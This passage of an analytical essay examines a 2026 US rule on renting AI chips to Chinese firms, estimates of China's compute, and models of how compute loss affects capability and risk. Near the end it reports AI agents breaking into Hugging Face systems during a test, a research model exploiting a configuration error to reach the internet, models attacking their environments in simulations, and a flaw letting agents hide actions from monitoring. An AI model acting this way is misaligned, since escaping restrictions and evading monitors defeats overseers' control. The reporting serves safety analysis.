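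A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites networked to work as a single pool. The rule also covers indirect service, as when a data centre rents chips to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip seller knew about the forbidden use.

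#### Licences, the 90-day window and exceptions

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with forbidden users. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports, according to the National Law Review (2026). Chips for the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, except in deals that involve only approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

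Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A two- or three-month run like DeepSeek's could just about finish in that time if it started on the day the rule took effect. A 145-day run would have had to start by 25 September to finish before the deadline. The threatened penalty is "future export restrictions", which would mainly hurt a data centre that needs more chips.

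Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, is exempt if the parties report it. ByteDance can therefore probably keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations, but it can't use the exemption for a system that generates new text or images. The bureau decides on other applications case by case. By late November, it had published no guidance on how data centres should apply.

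The rule might not survive a court challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to treat renting out computing power as outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate had not voted on it when the rule took effect. The bureau now argues that an operator "transfers" its chips when it starts using them for a forbidden customer.

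### The first two weeks

Nvidia went further than the rule required. It told Dell, Supermicro and other companies that build its chips into servers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report carried by CNA. The report's three sources, who had knowledge of the matter, did not know whether the halt was temporary. The halt also affected buyers in these countries that had no Chinese customers.

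Servers held in a warehouse are not in use, so the halt temporarily removed capacity as well as barring customers. How much compute is lost depends on how quickly Nvidia and its partners obtain licences or send the servers elsewhere. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that by late November sellers were seeking new customers for chips intended for data centres with Chinese clients. The sellers also told specialised cloud companies to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying chips. Before the rule, Nvidia had refused to supply only cloud companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

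Lenders pulled back too. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that some of the bankers financing the project had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and that ByteDance might drop the deal. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders in Malaysia began to reassess data centres that relied on Chinese demand. The country had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. If some of these projects never go ahead, the chips can still go to other countries, but only to data centres with buildings and electricity ready. If either is in short supply, barring a customer would also keep some chips out of use for a long time.

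The Malaysian government told all operators using advanced chips to follow the US rule, as The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported on 1 December. This makes it less likely that large Chinese contracts there will quietly continue.

Owners of machines already in operation were also looking for new users. Ronit Jain, head of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, said cloud companies in Asia that had been serving Tencent and other Chinese companies were trying to rent their excess capacity to Americans. His company's index for the B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A year earlier, it had been $4.55.

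We would expect prices to fall when machines change hands, but falling prices are weak evidence that the rule caused the transfers. Jain's index was already falling in October, before the rule came out, and American rents fell that autumn for other reasons as well. Jain is also building an exchange for computing power and benefits when trading increases. The reports of sellers looking for new buyers are better evidence, because they describe chips originally meant for Chinese use.

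Some of these chips may go to buyers the United States doesn't approve of. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale after the rule, and that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

### How much compute Chinese developers stood to lose

The loss depends on how much compute Chinese companies rented abroad and how much they had at home. Neither figure is public, but several researchers have estimated them.

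Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports directly point to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI says this smaller number equals about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

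Rented compute is harder to count, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting the chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out left about 16 million. Subtracting those used by the leading American AI developers left about 11 million, and subtracting other chips that weren't for rent left about 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented all of these only if no other customer had rented any, so the upper bound is far above any plausible amount.

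King's lower bound of 670,000 is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. She thinks the true number is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million. Some rentals may not have been discovered, so the true number might be higher than both estimates.

| Source of compute for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents | Share, if they rent 670,000 | Share, if they rent 1 million |
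|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | about 1.2 million | 47% | 42% |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 26% | 23% |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 1 million | 26% | 35% |
| Total | 2.5 to 2.9 million | | |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a similar total by a different method. Nick Corvino worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who counted chips by source got nearly the same number, and the two did not compare results until they had finished. Corvino admits that his method involves a lot of guessing and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

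The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to get about 24 percent of their compute from data centres abroad by the end of 2026 and 31 percent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. The institute placed about three-quarters of this capacity in Southeast Asia. On this forecast, rented chips would provide a large part of China's growth in compute. If the country's total compute doubled in 2027, rentals would account for 38 percent of the increase.

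Chinese companies therefore stood to lose roughly a quarter to a third of their compute. The actual loss should be smaller, because some of the rented chips run recommender systems, some customers are below the threshold, and some data centres may obtain licences. It could also vary widely between companies, since one that rents most of its compute in Malaysia would lose far more than one that owns its chips.

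#### The same machines, barred or removed

King's lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If a disaster had destroyed those machines while factories were sold out, prices would have risen and every buyer would have had to use slightly less computing power. The table compares this with barring Chinese companies from the same machines, assuming that machines can change hands freely and that all buyers react to prices in the same way.

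| | Chinese companies | Everyone else | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies barred from the machines | −26% | +4% | unchanged |
| The machines removed from use | −3% | −3% | −3% |

Long contracts would delay both outcomes. Because these outcomes differ, a government that wants to hold back particular developers prefers to bar them, while one that wants less AI training in total has to remove machines or prevent companies from making them. Barring Chinese companies leaves other companies with about 4 percent more compute, some of which American developers could use for their own frontier runs.

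### Which chips Chinese companies rented

A developer that loses a quarter of its compute may lose more than a quarter of its training capacity, because it can't use all of its chips for the same work. For example, it might rent that quarter abroad in large clusters of Blackwell chips, while the rest is Chinese chips that run finished models well but that its engineers can't yet use for large training runs. If it lost the rented clusters, it would be unable to train its next large model, even with three quarters of its compute left.

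Real Chinese developers are not in such an extreme position, but renting abroad gave them legal access to Blackwell chips, which they could not buy. The Financial Times reported that China's leading laboratories still relied heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially for the early stage of training, which uses the most compute. According to *China's Compute Year in Review*, ChinAI's translation of a Chinese account of the industry, new Chinese chip makers such as Moore Threads mostly wanted to compete with Nvidia's 4090, which Chinese companies use for running models, rather than with the chips that train frontier models.

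ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data centres. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument, because the thousands of chips in a run exchange results inside the foreign data centre, and engineers in China only have to send code and training data and check on progress. Distance would matter if a company tried to split one run between China and Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance have also used chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest models, which shows that such training is practical.

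A developer that loses a supplier can protect its training by running it on Nvidia chips it owns in China and moving its users to Chinese chips, roughly as DeepSeek did in 2025. This works only if it owns enough Nvidia chips, connected in one place. The loss then mainly affects the service to users or smaller experiments.

Legal sales of older chips could help a barred customer replace the computing power it lost. In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies could apply to buy Nvidia's H200, reportedly up to 75,000 per customer, according to King. That many chips could complete the 145-day run in about 193 days. The H200 is still useful for frontier training. Developers have kept using earlier generations for about four years, the Institute for Progress found, and in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful known clusters consisted mainly of H100s, H200s and their relatives. Losing rented Blackwells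 would slow a large run but would not necessarily stop it if the company had received its full allowance of H200s. The rented clusters may have been a bottleneck for a company that received few or none.

### Will Chinese models fall behind?

The US bureau writes that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies in the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The argument is that the rule blocks a large and growing source of the most suitable hardware, which Chinese manufacturers can't replace soon. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price, so buyers got the same performance for their money. But Chinese chips have been available only in smaller quantities, and a developer using the 910B would have to connect, power and repair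 three times as many chips for the same run.

Others expect Chinese chips to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year, which SemiAnalysis considered more than enough to meet a large domestic demand. SemiAnalysis used a conservative estimate of how many dies would work properly, and Huawei was also building its own factories.

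Huawei will not get all of SMIC's capacity, however, because SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory in addition to the processor die. The United States restricts the sale of this memory to China, and China's own memory maker, CXMT, was still building up production. Even with plenty of dies, China may be unable to make enough complete AI chips to replace the rented ones in 2027.

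Restrictions may also speed up the Chinese industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip development has advanced as US controls have tightened, and credits the shortage of compute with encouraging more efficient models, such as DeepSeek's. A rule that takes away rented Nvidia chips gives Alibaba and ByteDance a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips, and their orders would help pay for new factories. But the Chinese government was subsidising chip production before the controls, so it is hard to say how much of the progress the controls caused. Once published, efficient methods also help developers with more compute.

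These two expectations are compatible if they concern different years. Chinese developers could have less compute for training in 2027 and replace much of it in 2028 or later, if memory production grows and more of them learn to train on Chinese chips. How long they stay behind would depend mostly on those two conditions. DeepSeek's plan to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 will be an early test of whether the software is ready. However, training one model of that size would give little evidence of whether there are enough chips for everyone.

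By 1 December, the rule had been in force for less than two weeks. It had reportedly affected shipments, loans, rental offers and perhaps prices, but existing data centres could still serve their Chinese customers until February. Chinese models released in early 2027 will mostly come from training runs that began before the rule, so their quality would not show whether the rule had worked. Its effect on training should be easier to see in the second half of 2027, in models whose developers had to plan without rented Nvidia chips.

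## How much capability a given loss of compute costs

A developer that loses a supplier and finds no replacement has to train with less compute than it planned. The fourth premise is that the developer loses little capability as a result. This holds up well for a single training run but is weaker when the loss of compute lasts, because a developer also uses its chips to look for better ways of training.

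### From compute to error

While a language model trains, its developer tracks a measure of error called the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Even an ideal model would have a loss above zero, because no model can always predict the next token. That minimum is called the floor, and the part of the loss above it is the reducible error.

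A scaling law describes how the reducible error shrinks as compute grows. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results, which usually turns out to be a power law:

reducible error = constant × compute^(−α)

Cutting compute by 10 percent multiplies the reducible error by 0.9^(−α). In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put α at about 0.05, which makes the increase about half a percent. They fitted a curve without a floor, which makes the exponent look smaller. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a law with a floor and separate terms for parameters and training tokens. If a developer splits its compute optimally between the two, their numbers imply an α of about 0.15, so 10 percent less compute raises the reducible error by 1.6 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,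 still treat the 2022 law as the basic model.

The 2022 formula gives a loss of about 1.82 for Llama 3 405B, of which 1.69 is the floor. If Meta had trained the model on 10 percent fewer tokens, the loss would have been about 0.0025, or 0.14 percent, higher. These figures are rough because Meta used different data from DeepMind, but the effect would be tiny with any plausible exponent.

These laws cover the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Companies have published little about how much extra compute improves results at this stage. In OpenAI's published results for its o1 and o3 models, using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 26 to 88 percent. If the gain was the same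 for every tenfold increase, 10 percent less compute would have lowered the score by about 0.7 percentage points.

### From error to capability

A change in the loss does not tell a user which tasks the model can no longer do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is more useful here, because it combines the results of many tests into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it. Cunningham and colleagues compared models' index scores with the compute used to train them and found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

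points lost = 6.5 × ln(1/(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the share of training compute that the developer loses. A loss of 10 percent lowers the score by about 0.7 points, which is about two-thirds of the one-point gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to the next version, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The true drop may be smaller, because the slope comes from a comparison across models, and some models with more compute probably had better training methods too.

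The time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR, gives a similar result. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods and data but very different amounts of compute, so differences in ability should mostly come from compute. The time horizon rose in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.45. By that rule, 10 percent less compute shortens the horizon by just under 5 percent, for example from ten hours to about nine and a half.

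A single slope fit both model families well across four orders of magnitude of compute, but the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families from before 2025 also provide little evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

### How long the developer falls behind

A loss of capability can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose a developer's compute grows *g*-fold every year, and it loses a share *s* once. Growth then continues at the old pace. The developer is back at its old level when growth has made up for the loss, that is, when (1 − *s*) × *g*^t = 1. Solving for the time *t* in years gives:

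delay = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With fourfold growth, a 10 percent loss of compute causes a delay of ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln(4) = 0.076 years, or 28 days. The delay is longer if growth is slower. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing only about 2.2-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than that for a year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips.

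| Share of compute lost | Capabilities Index points lost | Delay in compute, fourfold growth | Delay in compute, 2.2-fold growth | Delay in capability, fourfold growth and steady software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 14 days | 24 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 0.7 | 28 days | 49 days | 15 days |
| 30% | 2.3 | 94 days | 165 days | 52 days |
| 50% | 4.5 | 183 days | 321 days | 102 days |

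The last column is shorter because compute is only one source of progress. Researchers also find better model designs, data and training methods, so later models need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that this software efficiency triples every year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this makes effective compute (operations multiplied by software efficiency) grow twelvefold a year.

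With their slope, this is about 16 points a year on the Capabilities Index, 9 from compute and 7 from software. If the developer fell 28 days behind in everything, its models would be 1.2 points worse than planned. If it fell behind only in compute, they would be 0.7 points worse, and progress in compute and software together would make up the difference in about 15 days. The delay is therefore at most 28 days, as long as software keeps improving at the old pace.

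### When experiments shrink as well

If a supplier withdrew for a long time, software might also improve more slowly, because developers find better methods mainly through experiments and would run fewer of them. Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues put this into a model. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and software efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experiment compute:

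rate of software improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is current software efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Because β is positive, each percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last.

Suppose a developer permanently has 10 percent less compute than planned, for both training and experiments, but its compute still grows fourfold a year. It always has the compute it planned to have 28 days earlier. Its software is as good as planned at first, but eventually falls 28 days behind too. From then on, the developer follows its original path exactly 28 days late. Under these assumptions, the actual delay equals the upper limit from the delay formula. If software progress also depends on researchers' work, the delay is somewhat shorter.

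The result is different if the supplier would have provided part of the developer's *growth*. In this model, capability grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Suppose a developer's fleet would have quadrupled every year, with one supplier providing a tenth of the new machines. Without that supplier, the fleet grows 3.7-fold a year, and the time horizon grows about 6 percent more slowly for as long as the shortfall continues. After five years, the developer is more than three months behind where it would have been.

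A general slowdown in the growth of compute can cause much longer delays. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. They calculated that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up software progress without more hardware, so it might overstate the delay.

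Some evidence also suggests that software progress depends on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, both of which help large models more than small ones. The first was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the second was a better balance between model size and training data. A developer with less compute benefits less from such improvements, even if it knows about them.

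Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only to the extent that the developer has enough compute to use them. Effective compute is then proportional to the square of training compute, so a 10 percent cut in training compute reduces effective compute by 19 percent. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected models to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

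### A model of a tenfold cut

In a 2026 modification of the AI Futures Model, a simulation for forecasting AI development, a developer that loses 90 percent of its R&D compute progresses about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The loss cuts the developer's training, its experiments and the automated researchers it runs by the same factor.

The calculation starts from effective training compute, E, which now stands for the developer's capability. It grows whenever the developer trains:

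growth of E per year = T × S

T is the number of operations per year the developer can use for training, and S is its software efficiency at that time. Other models multiply all past training operations by today's software efficiency. This understates the harm of a cut, because it treats each new method as improving operations the developer used years ago. Dividing the past operations by ten as well would overstate the harm, because the developer keeps the AI models it has already trained.

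The rate of progress, r, is the relative growth of E, or T × S ÷ E. When T falls to a tenth, r immediately falls to a tenth too. It then partly recovers according to this equation:

change in r per year = r × (g − r)

where g is the growth rate of T × S. If T stays constant after the cut, g is simply the growth rate of software efficiency. Progress speeds up again until capability grows as fast as software does.

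Software growth has also slowed, for two reasons. The first is that research effort has fallen by some factor *q*, which is smaller than 10 because researchers can partly make up for missing experiments. The second is that a developer with little hardware needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to find. If the difficulty rises with S^β, the two effects combine into a slowdown factor:

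slowdown = (*q* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If β is zero, the slowdown is *q*. If β is very large, software hardly improves, and the slowdown approaches 10. Surveys and interviews of AI researchers suggest that ten times more experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5. With *q* at 2.5, a β of 1 gives a slowdown of 5, and a β of 2 gives 6.3.

The simulation compares how long a developer takes to get from a starting capability level to a higher one in two cases. In the first, its compute and staff stop growing when it reaches the starting level. In the second, its compute drops by 90% at that point and stays there. The factor of six is relative to the first case, so it understates how far the developer would fall behind a rival whose compute kept growing.

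The model also treats all training as one continuous run. Real developers sometimes start again with a new design, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. But a cut two years before AI systems can take over all programming work gives a slowdown closer to fivefold, because human researchers still matter more then. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

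In this model, a tenfold cut in R&D compute makes each stage of progress take six times as long, so the time needed rises with the 0.78th power of the factor by which compute is cut. If this also held for small cuts, 10 percent less R&D compute would make each stage take about 8.5 percent longer, or 6 to 10 percent over the model's 80 percent interval. This is an extrapolation from a model that was not built to study the loss of a small supplier. The real effect is probably smaller, because a developer cancels its least promising experiments first.

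### How well researchers can replace experiments

Other estimates of the effect on research are smaller, but they leave out the direct loss of training compute. Based on the survey answers behind the factor of 2.5, a 10 percent cut in experiment compute would reduce research effort by about 4 percent.

Compute's share of spending gives another estimate. By the logic of Hulten's theorem, a small percentage cut to an input reduces research effort by that percentage times the input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two-thirds, losing 10 percent of it would reduce research effort by about 7 percent.

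Whitfill and colleagues use the opposite weights for OpenAI, two-thirds for staff and one-third for compute, which lowers the figure to 3.5 percent. They took these weights from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. But an automatically generated summary of that article gives the larger weight to compute, so the lower figure is uncertain.

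For larger cuts, the elasticity of substitution matters more than the shares. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, these companies bought far more compute per researcher, as expected if the two can easily replace each other. This gave an elasticity estimate of 2.58.

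Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of total compute. This number may matter more because experiments at close to full size take more compute as frontier models grow. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, but companies did not replace these experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero.

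The table applies these results to a developer with the same researchers but less experiment compute. It uses the constant-elasticity formula and assumes that researchers and experiments have equal weight. The elasticity of 0.7 is an estimate for workers and machines in American manufacturing.

| Elasticity between researchers and experiments | Research lost if experiment compute falls by 10% | Research lost if it falls by 90% |
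|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 76% |
| 0 | 10% | 90% |

For a 10 percent cut, the disagreement over the elasticity hardly matters unless the elasticity is almost exactly zero. Even if it is, a developer that also trains its next model with 10 percent less compute can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each one takes less compute.

The data behind both estimates are weak. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second calculation, this is close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

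Most of this debate concerns the opposite situation, in which a developer keeps its compute and gains a huge number of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the need to run experiments would limit these researchers less than studies of other industries suggest. It quotes Epoch AI's opposing view, which starts from the elasticity of 0.7 in manufacturing. Forethought calculates that, at that elasticity, even unlimited researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. It finds that limit implausibly low because brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models.

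Forethought also points out that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet software progress did not slow. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it is less convincing if much of the measured progress came from training runs getting larger, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also treats it as decisive whether the most important improvements already show their value in small models.

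*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with as much compute as a normal AI developer but a fifth of the employees, who work fifty times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress must believe that researchers' work matters a great deal, not just compute. That doesn't show that researchers could make up for lost chips, since a company may need both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research but leaves the limits set by experiment compute to later work.

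### When a small loss has a large effect

All these estimates assume that capability changes smoothly with compute. A small loss can do much more damage if a job needs a minimum number of chips or has a fixed deadline, or if a close rival is about to finish first.

#### A minimum size

The most obvious minimum on the number of chips in a training run comes from memory. The 28-terabyte checkpoint of a two-trillion-parameter model fills the memory of 350 H100s, leaving no room for intermediate results. A frontier training run uses so many more chips that it would stay far above this minimum after losing a few percent of them. The limit matters more for a small company or university whose machines can barely hold its model.

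Large experiments can more easily fall below the minimum number of chips they need. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips for research and runs four experiments on 5,000 chips each. If it loses 1,000 chips, it can run only three at that size, so losing 5 percent of its chips eliminates a quarter of its large experiments. If the engineers can adapt the fourth experiment to the remaining 4,000 chips, it takes a quarter longer instead. The effect is therefore large only if they can't adapt the experiment in time.

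#### A fixed deadline

Suppose the 145-day run described earlier uses machines that the developer has leased for 150 days. Losing a tenth of the chips at the start lengthens the run to 161 days, past the end of the lease. The developer can still finish on time by planning for about 7 percent fewer operations, which lowers the model's score on the Capabilities Index by about half a point.

Ending a training run early does more damage if the developer doesn't expect it. Engineers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, following a schedule they chose at the start. If they have to stop before this last phase, the model is worse than one trained for the same number of steps on a shorter schedule. A few weeks' warning is enough to bring the phase forward. A loss of compute that makes the developer miss a deadline therefore does the most harm when the developer learns of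 it late, or when a late model is useless, as with a bid for a government contract that has a closing date.

#### A close race

If only the first developer to reach some goal gets the reward, a delay of a few weeks can decide who wins. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and the gap between their finishing dates varies randomly with a standard deviation of 60 days. Delaying one developer by 28 days lowers its chance of winning from 50 to about 32 percent. If the standard deviation is 180 days, its chance falls only to about 44 percent. The delay would barely change the odds for a developer that is a year ahead.

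Many races in AI are less close than this. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the slope used above, training with a tenth of the compute lowers a model's score on the Capabilities Index by about 15 points, or roughly a year of progress. Losing 10 percent of the remaining compute would lower it by only another 0.7 points.

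Developers that fall behind can also copy. The most effective way is probably to train on the answers of a rival's stronger model, loosely called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but does not close it. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas others have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion. But the leader can keep its best models private for a while, and a follower that copies a new method may need another three months for its own training run. Copying can therefore help a developer catch up after a small loss of compute, but it can't help a developer reach a new capability first.

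Customers may not notice a small difference in capability. Human judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to its smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. A model that is 0.7 points weaker could easily sell just as well, especially if it is cheaper.

A small gap would matter much more if it grew by itself. Developers use their best models to speed up their own research, so a company with a weaker model also makes slower progress towards the next one. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, a gap between two otherwise equal developers shrinks over time if each additional index point raises research productivity by less than about 15 percent, and grows if the increase is larger. They calculate an increase of about 9 percent per point from the speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, and think even this is probably too high. At 9 percent, a developer 0.7 points behind does its research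 about 6 percent more slowly at first, then gradually catches up. But they also think the value has been rising, and above 15 percent even a 28-day delay could become a lasting disadvantage.

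## Whether a loss of compute lowers risk

The argument's last premise is that risk changes no more than capability does. Risk here means the chance that an AI system causes serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its developer's intentions. A loss of compute can change this chance by making the model less capable, by changing how carefully the developer tests, monitors and guards it, or by changing how far the developer is ahead of or behind its rivals.

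Losing a small supplier could raise risk without reducing capability if the developer makes up for the lost compute by cutting monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much compute as running it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to run models during training and research and 20 units to monitor them, then loses 5 percent of the total, or 6 units. If it spreads the loss evenly, it runs and monitors its models 5 percent less. If it takes the whole loss from monitoring, the models become as capable as planned, but the developer has 30 percent less compute for monitoring them.

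Researchers have measured fairly well how compute affects capability. The evidence on how it affects care and relative position is mostly news reports, companies' own tests and argument.

### What developers do with extra time

A delay lowers risk if developers or governments use the time to make later models safer. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, losing a tenth of it sets the developer back by about four weeks. OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 show what a large developer can do in a few weeks, although OpenAI had not lost a supplier.

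In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer because it wanted a safer and more secure training environment first, and restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had enough chips for large runs. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than 100,000 of them, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

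Stopping a 145-day run for two weeks delays it about as much as losing 9 percent of its chips on the first day. But OpenAI kept all its machines during its two-week pause and could use them for other work. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Engineers cut risky programs off from the internet, extended monitoring, and moved safety research into more secure environments before other work. A developer that lost 9 percent of its chips would face about the same delay but have fewer machines for such work.

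OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In simulations where the models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These figures do not isolate the effect of the delay, because OpenAI also credits several long-running research projects for the improvement.

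A second pause gives more direct evidence. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which showed that the summer's work had left gaps. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but by late October the two organisations had not verified this. The pause led to specific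 repairs, but there is no independent measurement of how much they lowered risk.

The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI Futures Model, thinks delay is most valuable when AI systems are already very capable, because moving too fast is then more dangerous and the systems can help with safety research. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* calculates that a constant reduction in R&D compute gains most of its extra time at lower levels of capability. By this reasoning, a supply cut several years before the most dangerous models would mostly add time when it is less useful. The group makes an exception for developers that cannot protect their models well, because slowing the leader leaves less for others to steal or copy.

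### What a developer cuts when compute is short

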